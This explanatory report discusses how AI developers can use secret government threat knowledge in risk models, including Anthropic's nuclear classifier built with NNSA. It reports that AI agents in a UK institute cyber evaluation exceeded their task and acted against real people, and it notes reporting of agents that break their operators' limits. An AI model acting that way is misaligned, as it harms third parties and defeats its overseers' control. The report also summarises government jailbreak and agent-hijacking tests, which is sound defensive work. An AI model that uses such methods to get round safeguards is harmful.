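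Developers also worry about what will happen to information after they hand it over. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reputational damage, lawsuits and the fear that competitors will not report their own problems among the likely obstacles to reporting. It adds that a duty to disclose test results might discourage some companies from testing thoroughly.

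Freedom-of-information laws are another concern, because documents that a government holds may become public. NIST told people who commented on its draft guidelines that their comments could be released under such a law. US law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which should cover much of what a developer would submit in confidence. But the agency initially decides whether the exemption applies, and the company may have to argue for it.

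Competition law matters mainly when developers talk to each other. Rivals that discuss prices or coordinate release dates risk accusations of collusion, but a private briefing to a government agency carries little of that risk. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. They did not address agreements to delay the release of an AI model.

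Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive details of how a developer trains and deploys its models, while governments, other developers and independent experts all receive safety test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. Reports to other developers and independent experts could leave out the developer's name, although readers might guess it from the tests described. Governments would normally see the name. A developer could send information about dangerous capabilities only to selected agencies.

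Kolt and colleagues restrict who receives information mainly to protect commercial secrets, which are not always the same as dangerous ones. Under their biosecurity proposals, the list of biology papers used in training would go only to governments, while evidence that a model could help someone make a pandemic pathogen would also go to competitors and outside experts. They require those experts to have strong information security, and they recognise that attackers might intercept reports. Even so, a biosecurity specialist might well want the evidence restricted more tightly than the list of papers. NIST is more cautious, suggesting that a developer may need to share sensitive documents only with national security authorities.

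The proposal also explains in detail what a company should tell a government about its model, but hardly discusses what the government should tell the company about attackers. The 2026 executive order has a similar imbalance. Developers that volunteer a covered model for government access get confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property, but no firm promise of detailed results.

### Do governments classify too much?

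Critics argue that governments keep far more secret than they need to and weaken their own defences by doing so. The US commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 reached this conclusion in 2004, finding that security rules encouraged officials to overclassify information and keep it from other agencies. Officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The same year, a senior Pentagon security official who helped to run the classification system told Congress that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified, though this was a guess rather than a measurement.

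The White House's *21st Century Government* presents the 2009 order as a remedy for over-classification. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, and requires them to leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* records that President Clinton's 1995 order had the same rule about doubt, but a 2003 amendment removed it.

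The classification system is also very large. When the 2009 order came out, the Federation of American Scientists counted more than 2,000 guides telling officials what to classify. The order set up a centre to deal with a backlog of more than 400 million pages of classified records at least 25 years old, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

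Defenders of secrecy reply that pieces of information that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The White House's 2009 order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that the separate facts do not, and revealing it would damage national security. Repeated advice to a developer could reveal such a connection. Suppose a company submits 20 slightly different models to a classified test and learns only whether each one is above or below the threshold. No single result reveals much, but by comparing the models the company might work out which abilities the test measures. Someone who stole the company's records could do the same.

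This reply justifies some secrecy that looks excessive from outside, but it does not explain the secrecy of hundreds of millions of pages of old records. It is also hard to test, because an official can always say that a harmless fact might reveal something sensitive when combined with other facts, and only people with access to those other facts can judge the claim.

The critics' evidence is limited too, because it comes from old records. These show that governments are slow to release secrets, but developers need recent information about active groups, and outsiders have little evidence of how much of that is overclassified. The commission's point about incentives applies more directly. An official risks very little by refusing a developer's request but could lose their career by approving a harmful disclosure. Developers should therefore not take a refusal as a sign that the information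 or their model is dangerous.

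## How can an adviser inform a risk model without disclosing secrets?

An adviser can often tell a developer that its risk model is wrong without revealing how they know. The advice may be comments on a draft, answers to a few questions, a rewritten report or the results of a test. It may also come through employees with security clearances, an organisation that pools many companies' data, or software that calculates with numbers only their owner can see. The seven channels differ in what the developer learns and what the adviser reveals.

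### Comments on the developer's draft

A developer can write out its risk model and ask an adviser to mark what is wrong or missing. In the invented utilities example, the developer assumed 30 criminal groups, but an agency knows of 60. The agency can write "your number of groups is too low" without naming a group or a source. The developer still doesn't know the right number, but it can recalculate the harm its AI model adds using higher ones. That harm would rise from $45M a year to $67.5M with 45 groups and to $90M with 60.

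An adviser who reads the whole draft can also correct mistakes the developer never thought to ask about. This developer multiplied average success rates, which assumes that all the groups are equally skilled. An adviser could write "some of these groups are far better than the rest", again without naming anyone. If half of the 60 groups are as skilled as in the earlier version of the example, the expected harm without the AI model is about $217M a year, rather than the $90M expected if all are equally skilled. The comment about skill would then change the result more than the comment about numbers.

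Government testers have commented on at least one developer's reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute with identifying where the company's threat models might need more evidence. Its *Voluntary commitments* says the company also uses feedback from outside experts to identify risks. Anthropic gives no example of an estimate that changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how much these comments improved its risk models.

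The developer discloses more than the adviser in this exchange. Its draft may contain unpublished test results, and a detailed threat model partly describes how to carry out an attack. But the adviser can also reveal something, or mislead the developer, by leaving an entry unmarked. If the adviser corrects the number of groups but not the number of attempts, the developer may assume the second figure is right, when the adviser may know nothing about attempts or be unable to discuss them. One remedy is for the adviser to mark every entry "too low", "too high", "consistent with what we know" or "no comment", and to use "no comment" both when it does not know and when it cannot say.

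The draft can influence the adviser too. Psychologists have found that people who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, so an adviser who reads "30" may consider 45 a large correction. Advisers can reduce this effect by privately writing down their own estimates before opening the draft.

### Closed questions

A developer that doesn't want to show its draft can ask questions with a fixed set of answers. It should first work out which answer would change its decision. Suppose it has decided to strengthen its safeguards if the AI model would add more than $60M of expected harm a year, and each group accounts for $1.5M of that harm. Forty groups would reach the limit, so the developer only has to ask the agency whether there are more than 40. If the agency says yes, the developer can strengthen its safeguards without learning exactly how many groups there are.

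The developer learns more from a range. If the agency says there are between 50 and 100 groups, the added harm is between $75M and $150M, assuming the other estimates are right. An adviser can also rank scenarios by likelihood, which helps a developer choose what to test first. But the first scenario could be ten times as likely as the second or only slightly more likely, and the ranking doesn't show which.

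Repeated questions can expose a secret completely. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole number between 1 and 1,000, because each well-chosen question halves the possibilities, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To find the number 60, a developer could ask whether there are more than 500 groups, then 250, 125 and 62, and hear "no" each time. Six more questions, about 31, 47, 55, 59, 61 and 60, would then identify the number. A developer can run the same kind of search unintentionally if it submits drafts with 30, then 100, then 50 groups and the agency comments on each.

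Advisers have to limit the number of questions they answer. They should count all the questions from one company together, and ideally include those from other companies that might compare answers. Limiting precision is safer still. If an adviser will say only whether a secret number is below 20, from 20 to 49, from 50 to 99, or higher, repeated questions about that number reveal only its band. The bands must stay fixed, because someone who hears "50 to 99" one year and "60 to 120" the next can work out that an unchanged number lies between 60 and 99.

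Because a refusal can also give something away, the agency should decide which subjects it will discuss before it hears any questions.

Closed questions work badly when the developer has overlooked something. An adviser asked to rank three scenarios can't say that a fourth worries them more, unless the developer also offers the answer "something important is missing".

### Sanitised versions

Agencies can also rewrite restricted information for people with less access. Some US intelligence reports have a "tear line", and the text below it omits sensitive details so that the agency can share that part more widely.

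In the utilities example, the agency might use a secret report to name all 60 groups, explain how it tracks them and record where each one has failed. In a sanitised version, it might say that several dozen groups attack utilities and that most of them fail at the third step. "Several dozen" could mean 36 or 80, so the developer would not know how many groups there are. The point about failures would be more useful, because the developer would know to check carefully whether its AI model helps with the third step. That point could also help attackers, so the agency might leave it out of a public version and give it to the developer privately.

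The contents of a sanitised warning depend on its intended readers. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies publicly described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. They explained the group's methods in detail and revealed that it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, but did not say how many organisations it had tried and failed to enter. The warning gave people who defend networks what they needed, which was information about what to look for. A developer could use it to build a scenario, but would need another source for how often such attacks fail.

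An agency that removes details to protect a source may also remove ones that a risk model needs, such as the date of the information or how confident the analysts are. Readers may also be able to identify a victim by comparing separate versions, so the agency has to track everything it has released on a subject. The information ages while the agency does this review.

Sometimes someone has already published a good estimate, and the agency can tell the developer to trust that report instead of writing its own. This reveals little beyond the agency's opinion of the report.

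### Tests in the adviser's own setting

An agency that can't share its secrets with the developer may still be able to use them to test the AI model. Specialists with access to restricted information write the test questions, run the model in a secure setting and mark its answers. The developer receives a summary.

There is good reason to keep even unclassified questions from the developer, which could train its model to do badly on them. According to techUK (2024), a trade body for technology companies, the UK institute decided early on not to publish its detailed results and methods because it wanted to prevent manipulation.

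In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the fullest public accounts of government testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with CAISI that July on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI's specialists first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then found a way to exploit them by also hijacking the AI agent. Their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

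The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Its specialists looked for universal jailbreaks, which bypass the safeguards for many different requests. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained the software that monitors conversations. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its specialists could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

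Both government bodies also attacked Anthropic's classifiers, its software for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. They reported various weaknesses before and after release, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

The testers had far more access than an ordinary attacker. Both companies gave them AI models without some or all of their safeguards, along with unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. OpenAI also let the UK's AI Security Institute read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off the system that bans accounts. The institute agreed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had needed such access. A developer can use these findings to fix weaknesses, but can't use them directly as estimates of how often attackers succeed. For example, CAISI's success rate of about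 50% is how often a finished attack worked, and doesn't account for the chance that anyone else would have discovered it.

Almost everything the companies reported receiving concerned weaknesses in their own products. Governments have little reason to hide such weaknesses from the company that has to fix them. The 2025 work is therefore good evidence that government testers can improve safeguards, but weak evidence that they can use testing to pass on conclusions drawn from secret facts about attackers. OpenAI says CAISI had also evaluated its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but does not describe what the company learned about those risks.

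Newer agreements allow for more secrecy. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test the companies' AI models before and after release, including in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

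The agreements also support information-sharing, but NIST does not specify what a developer receives after a classified test. In the utilities example, a useful summary would be that the model roughly doubles the chance of success at the last step. Calling the model "a serious concern" might persuade the developer to strengthen its safeguards, but would not give it a number to enter in the formula.

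Testing also endangers the developer's secrets. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks of giving outsiders access to a model, including theft, accidental exposure, compromised login details and access that lasts too long. Running the model on the developer's servers would reduce some of these risks, but the developer might then be able to read the secret questions in its logs. The agency could protect the questions by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over a copy of the model, its most valuable product.

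The tests can cause harm. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as an attacker. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tests with restricted internet access are safer, but may underestimate what an attacker could do.

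Politics can also interrupt this channel. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new AI models from the UK institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a UK minister announced the following month that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By then the US government had reversed its request, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

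*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release. A developer that relies on a foreign agency's tests should have another source of advice in case the tests stop.

### Employees with security clearances

Some facts make sense only together. To understand the threat to utilities, a developer might need to know how many of the 60 groups are skilled, how those groups choose their targets and which reports the agency doubts. A few of its employees with security clearances could read all of this in a secure room, question the analysts and adjust a copy of the risk model there. The US government already sponsors clearances for some employees of companies that run critical infrastructure.

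Sharing the result outside the room is harder, because even the final answer can reveal a classified figure. If the cleared employees raise the expected harm from $45M to $90M and change nothing else, any colleague who knows the formula can divide $90M by $1.5M and learn that the classified number of groups is 60.

The developer could instead keep two versions of its risk model. The unclassified version would use a wide range, such as 20 to 100 groups, and the classified version would use the agency's figure. The cleared employees would then need permission to disclose only whether the developer's planned safeguards are still adequate, which reveals much less than a new total.

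Employing people with security clearances gives the developer the most information but concentrates it in very few people. Their colleagues cannot check their reasoning, and the company may lose the knowledge when they leave. A US clearance normally requires citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers. Because cleared employees cannot forget what they have read, they may also reveal a secret without stating it, for example by suddenly arguing in an ordinary meeting for a much larger estimate of the number of groups.

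### Organisations that pool information

Sometimes no single adviser has all the relevant information. Suppose the developer got its figure from a security firm that tracks 30 groups that attack utilities, and another firm tracks 24. An intermediary that sees both lists finds 12 groups on both, so together the firms know of 42 groups.

The overlap also helps estimate how many groups neither firm has noticed. The first firm tracks half of the groups on the second firm's list. If it tracks half of all groups, its 30 groups imply a total of 60. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two firms discover groups independently. If both mostly notice the most visible groups, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low.

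Many industries have intermediaries called information sharing and analysis centres. In 1998, the US government encouraged critical industries to establish them. Members report attacks, and the centre's analysts combine the reports and send out warnings, often without naming the victims. Coloured labels show how far recipients may pass the information on. At the strictest level, only the individuals who received it may use it.

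Companies may hesitate to report a break-in to anyone who could punish them for it. The organisation that runs the North American centre for electricity also enforces the industry's security rules, so it keeps the centre separate from its enforcement work.

In 2025, the AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* also describes a plan to share the company's approach to a nuclear safeguard through the Forum. Because its members are AI developers, the Forum is better placed to learn how people misuse AI models than how often attacks on utilities fail. To learn the failure rate, developers would need to work with the utilities' own centre.

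Governments can act as intermediaries too. In October 2026, US agencies asked organisations that train and test advanced AI agents to report incidents in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks its operator's limits. The reports would go to the renamed CAISI and a centre at the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also want reports of near misses, which could help fill the gap in data on loss of control. But because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports could mean that agents are misbehaving more often or that companies are more willing to admit it.

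Pooling information through an intermediary works best with many members. In a region with three utilities, readers of an incident report may recognise the victim even if the intermediary removes its name. The intermediary also becomes an attractive target, since a thief who breaks in gets every member's information at once.

### Calculations with hidden inputs

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust an intermediary. For example, a simple form of secure multi-party computation lets three security firms learn how many attacks they have seen altogether without disclosing their own counts to each other. If the first firm has seen 12 attacks, it picks three random-looking numbers that add up to 12, such as 90, −45 and −33. It keeps one and gives one to each of the other firms, which do the same with their own counts. Each firm then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the result.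 The three results add up to the total number of attacks.

In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a pilot of such methods in which six large companies combined encrypted records of 49 security incidents. The companies learned which failures of their defences had led to the largest losses, without showing one another their records. A developer could use results of this kind to estimate the harm per successful attack. A related technique could count the groups that appear on two firms' lists without revealing either list, and the estimate of 60 groups requires only that count.

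Another approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. An agency could put its test questions into the enclave, the developer could put in its AI model, and only the score would come out. OpenMined, a non-profit, has piloted this with the UK institute and Anthropic, using a small public model as a stand-in. The pilot did not show that either side would trust an enclave with real secrets. Using an enclave to combine an agency's classified threat data with a developer's risk model appears to be only a proposal so far.

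Hiding an input doesn't help if the developer can calculate it from the result. If an agency secretly supplies the number of groups and the developer supplies everything else, a result of $90M again reveals that there are 60 groups. The software could output only whether the harm exceeds the developer's $60M limit, but the developer could learn that without cryptography by asking the agency whether there are more than 40 groups. These methods are more useful when many organisations contribute, because a total then reveals little about any one of them. But they can't detect honest mistakes in the data an organisation enters.

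### Which channel to use

Comments and closed questions are the cheapest way to start because they need no special buildings or software. The developer can also use them to learn whether a more precise answer would affect its decision.

Developers should also seek advice early. If a model can cause harm during training, waiting until shortly before release is too late. Risks now emerge during the development of AI models as well as after release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute plans to work out good practice with developers.

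| What the developer needs | Channel to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes or gaps in its scenarios | Comments on its draft | The adviser sees the company's secrets |
| The rough size of one parameter | Closed questions | Repeated answers can reveal the exact figure |
| Background on how attackers work | Sanitised version | Useful details may be missing |
| Whether its AI model helps with a secret task | Test in the adviser's setting | The summary may be too vague |
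| How several secret facts fit together | Cleared employees | Colleagues cannot check the result |
| Attack rates from scattered records | Intermediary | Members may not report everything |
| Totals from organisations that will not show their data | Calculation with hidden inputs | The result may reveal an input |

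## What did Anthropic's work with the US nuclear agency show?

The best-documented case of a developer using secret government knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting. It then gave the company a sanitised list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a safeguard. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted other companies and agencies to copy the partnership and so had a reason to present it favourably.

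### The tests and the list

NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They wanted to know whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing weapons. The tests took place in a top-secret environment, and Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been used in one before. The pilot moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

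This arrangement suited the law on Restricted Data, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, because NNSA's specialists could ask the questions and judge the answers without showing either to Anthropic. But it also made the company dependent on them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in 2025, Anthropic reported running no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. To protect sensitive information, NNSA gave the company "only high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic did not publish the results.

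Anthropic was much more open about biology in the same document. It gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an increase of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of five times or more as a significant additional risk. The result was close enough to the lower limit that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. Readers can object to the small groups or the choice of limits, but they have no comparable nuclear score or limit to examine.

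After a year of testing, NNSA used its findings to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about developing nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. The staff used the list to build a classifier, which Anthropic compares to a spam filter, to label conversations as potentially harmful or benign.

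### Checking the classifier without real data

Anthropic and NNSA then tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which are messages invented for a test, because NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic used NNSA's comments to improve the classifier, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

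Advisers in other fields could use the same method if they can recognise a dangerous request and provide examples that give away no secrets. A bank's fraud investigators, for instance, could help a developer detect requests for help with fraud without showing it any customer's records.

However, the prompts could cover only subjects that NNSA was willing to describe. If naming a subject would have revealed a secret, NNSA would presumably have left it out of the list and the examples. The classifier could then miss every conversation on that subject and still score well. NNSA could look for such gaps by running the classifier on classified prompts on its own systems and telling Anthropic only how many the classifier missed. Anthropic does not mention such a check.

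### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It did not say how many prompts were harmful, but the three figures are enough to work out the proportion. Since every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed must make up the 3.8% of all prompts that it got wrong:

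0.052 × harmful share = 0.038, so harmful share ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. The headline accuracy of 96% therefore comes from a test with an unusually high share of harmful prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have been 73% accurate on this test. Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so a classifier could be almost 100% accurate there without flagging any.

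The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because the test included only 80 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. The test therefore rules out false-positive rates above about 3.7% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. This does not fully support Anthropic's conclusion that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions.

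If harmful conversations are rare, a false-positive rate of 3.7% would make most of the classifier's flags wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have 100,000 conversations with Claude on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of those but also flag about 3,700 harmless ones, so only one flag in 40 would be correct. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, it would flag about 100 harmless conversations, and roughly half its flags would be correct. To show that the rate is as low as 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

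The detection rate is more certain because most of the prompts were harmful. With 220 harmful prompts, the range is about 91% to 97% after allowing for chance. Both ranges assume that real conversations resemble the synthetic ones and that Anthropic did not adjust the classifier on the prompts it used for the final score. Doing so would inflate the score, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the final prompts were new.

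### Real conversations

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on a limited amount of Claude traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In real use, it soon flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. The synthetic prompts had not revealed this weakness.

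Anthropic resolved these false alarms with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together. The added context showed that the users were discussing current events. In the invented example, a second check that cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept all the correct flags would leave about 185 harmless conversations alongside the 95 harmful ones. About one flag in three would then be correct, instead of one in 40. A classifier with a fairly high false-positive rate can therefore be useful if something else reviews its flags, although each extra check might also clear a dangerous conversation.

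Anthropic thinks the classifier performed well in real use, but it has given no false-alarm rate for real traffic. Its one example of a correct detection involved testers on its own staff, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic prompts because nobody had written the testers' prompts with the classifier in mind. But the testers also weren't trying to evade it, as someone seeking a weapon might.

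### What the agency's advice changed

NNSA's advice gave Anthropic a new safeguard and a better idea of which nuclear topics matter. The company probably could not have drawn up an equally good list of these topics from public sources, because it would not have known which widely discussed topics are harmless and which obscure ones are dangerous. Risk modelers can use this knowledge to build scenarios and decide what to monitor.

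Nothing in the public record indicates that the advice changed an estimate. Anthropic has not published estimates of how many groups seek nuclear weapons, where they usually fail, or how much Claude would help them. NNSA's "high-level metrics" may include such estimates, but outsiders cannot tell.

The nuclear classifier may well have reduced the risk, but it is hard to say by how much. Its detection rate of 94.8% in the test does not mean that the risk fell by 94.8%. If the classifier monitored a fifth of conversations, for example, it would catch only about 19% of the harmful ones, even if it performed as well as it had in the test. Someone whom Anthropic stopped could also turn to another company's model.

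The classifier could eventually help estimate one parameter, the number of people who try to use Claude for nuclear weapons work. But false alarms would make the number of flags hard to interpret. In the earlier example, the classifier flags about 3,800 conversations, and if the number of harmful conversations tripled from 100 to 300, flags would rise by only about 5%. Anthropic could easily mistake that for an increase in harmless conversations during a busy week of news, so it would have to count the conversations that still appear harmful after further review.

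### Is the threat realistic?

Some observers doubt that AI models can do much to help anyone build a nuclear weapon. A contributor to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2025) pointed to AI-generated bomb drawings that Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, had mocked online. The drawings were much worse than diagrams on Wikipedia. The contributor also argued that a design is of little use without fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion), which is "difficult to impossible to get". On this view, AI-designed weapons will not be a problem soon and may never be one.

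The drawings prove little, because a model that draws a device badly may still answer written questions about it well, and drawings from 2025 are a poor guide to what later models can do.

The argument about material is much stronger. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough fissile material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. An AI model that made the second step certain would raise that to 1 in 1,000, but could raise it further only by helping the group get the material. Controls on the material therefore limit the risk, however much the model helps with making the weapon.

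But even in this example the risk increases tenfold, and one success would do enormous harm. The limit also does not apply to a government that already has the material. Anthropic's 2025 system card sets a separate and more serious threshold for helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and the company believed its models were still far from reaching it.

The blog's contributor could see why NNSA wanted to investigate, and investigating is reasonable even for someone who expects a reassuring answer. Anthropic also built the classifier with legitimate users in mind, because an overly cautious AI model might refuse to help with ordinary nuclear engineering coursework. If the risk is very small, sparing these users from refusals may be a large part of the classifier's value, which makes its false-positive rate even more important.

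### Other developers and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic called the partnership a blueprint for other developers, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to copy, but Anthropic expected other developers to work with NNSA too. Those developers would need access to the indicators and someone qualified to check the tool's results on their own models.

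In January 2025, OpenAI announced a different arrangement with the government, in which the developer's staff would advise the nuclear specialists. It agreed to supply AI models to three national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, among other subjects. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses and advise on AI safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

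CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are closer to the first stage of Anthropic's work because they too allow classified testing. They build on earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that Microsoft will also work with government scientists to develop shared datasets for testing. These could serve the same purpose as the synthetic nuclear prompts. None of the announcements mentions a list of indicators like NNSA's, although a company could be using one without saying so.

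Anthropic's relationship with the government broke down in early 2026 over an unrelated matter, the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Trump administration responded by ordering all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, O'Brien and Toropin reported for the Associated Press. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The spokesperson did not say in the statement whether the nuclear tests would continue.

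If NNSA stopped helping, Anthropic could keep running the classifier on its own computers, though the indicators would gradually become out of date. But if it still relied on NNSA for the tests as completely as it did in 2025, it would have no substitute for them, and nobody at the company could tell whether each new model might provide more nuclear information than the last.

The government's newer reviews of advanced AI models are at least as secret as the nuclear tests. The White House finished a voluntary framework for these reviews by the beginning of August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal which companies took part.

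## How much weight should a developer give to advice it cannot check?

Anthropic could not check the reasoning behind the high-level results it received from US nuclear specialists. A developer in that position can treat its advisers' claims as evidence, rather than trusting them completely or ignoring them, and ask how often the advisers would say the same thing if it were false.

### Updating on advice

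In the invented utilities example, the expected harm is $45M a year if 30 criminal groups attack utilities and $90M if 60 do. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance of 30 groups and a 30% chance of 60. The expected harm is then 0.7 × $45M + 0.3 × $90M, or $58.5M a year.

The developer shows an adviser its figure of 30, and the adviser replies "too low". The developer believes this adviser would say so 80% of the time if there were 60 groups, and 20% of the time if there were 30. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

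probability of 60 groups = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

The expected harm rises to about $73M. If the adviser had looked at the figure and not called it too low, the probability that there are 60 groups would have fallen to about 10% and the expected harm to about $49M.

When an adviser says a developer's risk estimate is too low, how far the developer should raise it depends on how much more often the adviser says this when it is true than when it is false. If an adviser never misses a threat but raises many false alarms, their warnings are weak evidence.

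| Adviser | Says "too low" if there are 60 groups | Says "too low" if there are 30 | Probability of 60 after hearing "too low" | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says it | 100% | 100% | 30% | $58.5M |
| Raises many false alarms | 95% | 60% | 40% | $63M |
| As in the example | 80% | 20% | 63% | $73M |
| Very accurate | 95% | 5% | 89% | $85M |

A developer will usually have to guess these percentages, and it can include its doubts in the calculation. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the adviser in the example knows nothing about the subject and says "too low" half the time, whatever the true number of groups. It should then expect to hear "too low" 65% of the time if there are 60 groups and 35% if there are 30. Hearing "too low" would raise the probability of 60 groups to 44% instead of 63%.

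### Advisers who share a source

A second, equally reliable adviser might also say "too low". If that adviser reached the view independently, the probability of 60 groups rises from 63% to 87%, and the expected harm rises to about $84M. If the second adviser only read the same report as the first, the probability should stay at 63%. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that they used the same report, the probability should rise to 72%.

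Repeated advice can make a developer much too certain. If five advisers said "too low" and the developer treated them as independent, it would put the probability of 60 groups at 99.8%. If all five had relied on the same report, the probability should still be 63%.

US intelligence agencies made a similar mistake before the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, traces that judgement largely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who falsely claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. After the war, investigators found no evidence of such facilities and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

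The evidence looked much broader than it was. US military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball in less than two years, and the agencies told policymakers that their conclusion came from multiple sources. Three other people had described mobile facilities, but in only one report each. One later retracted his claim. Intelligence officers had already judged another to be a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, so analysts started using it again.

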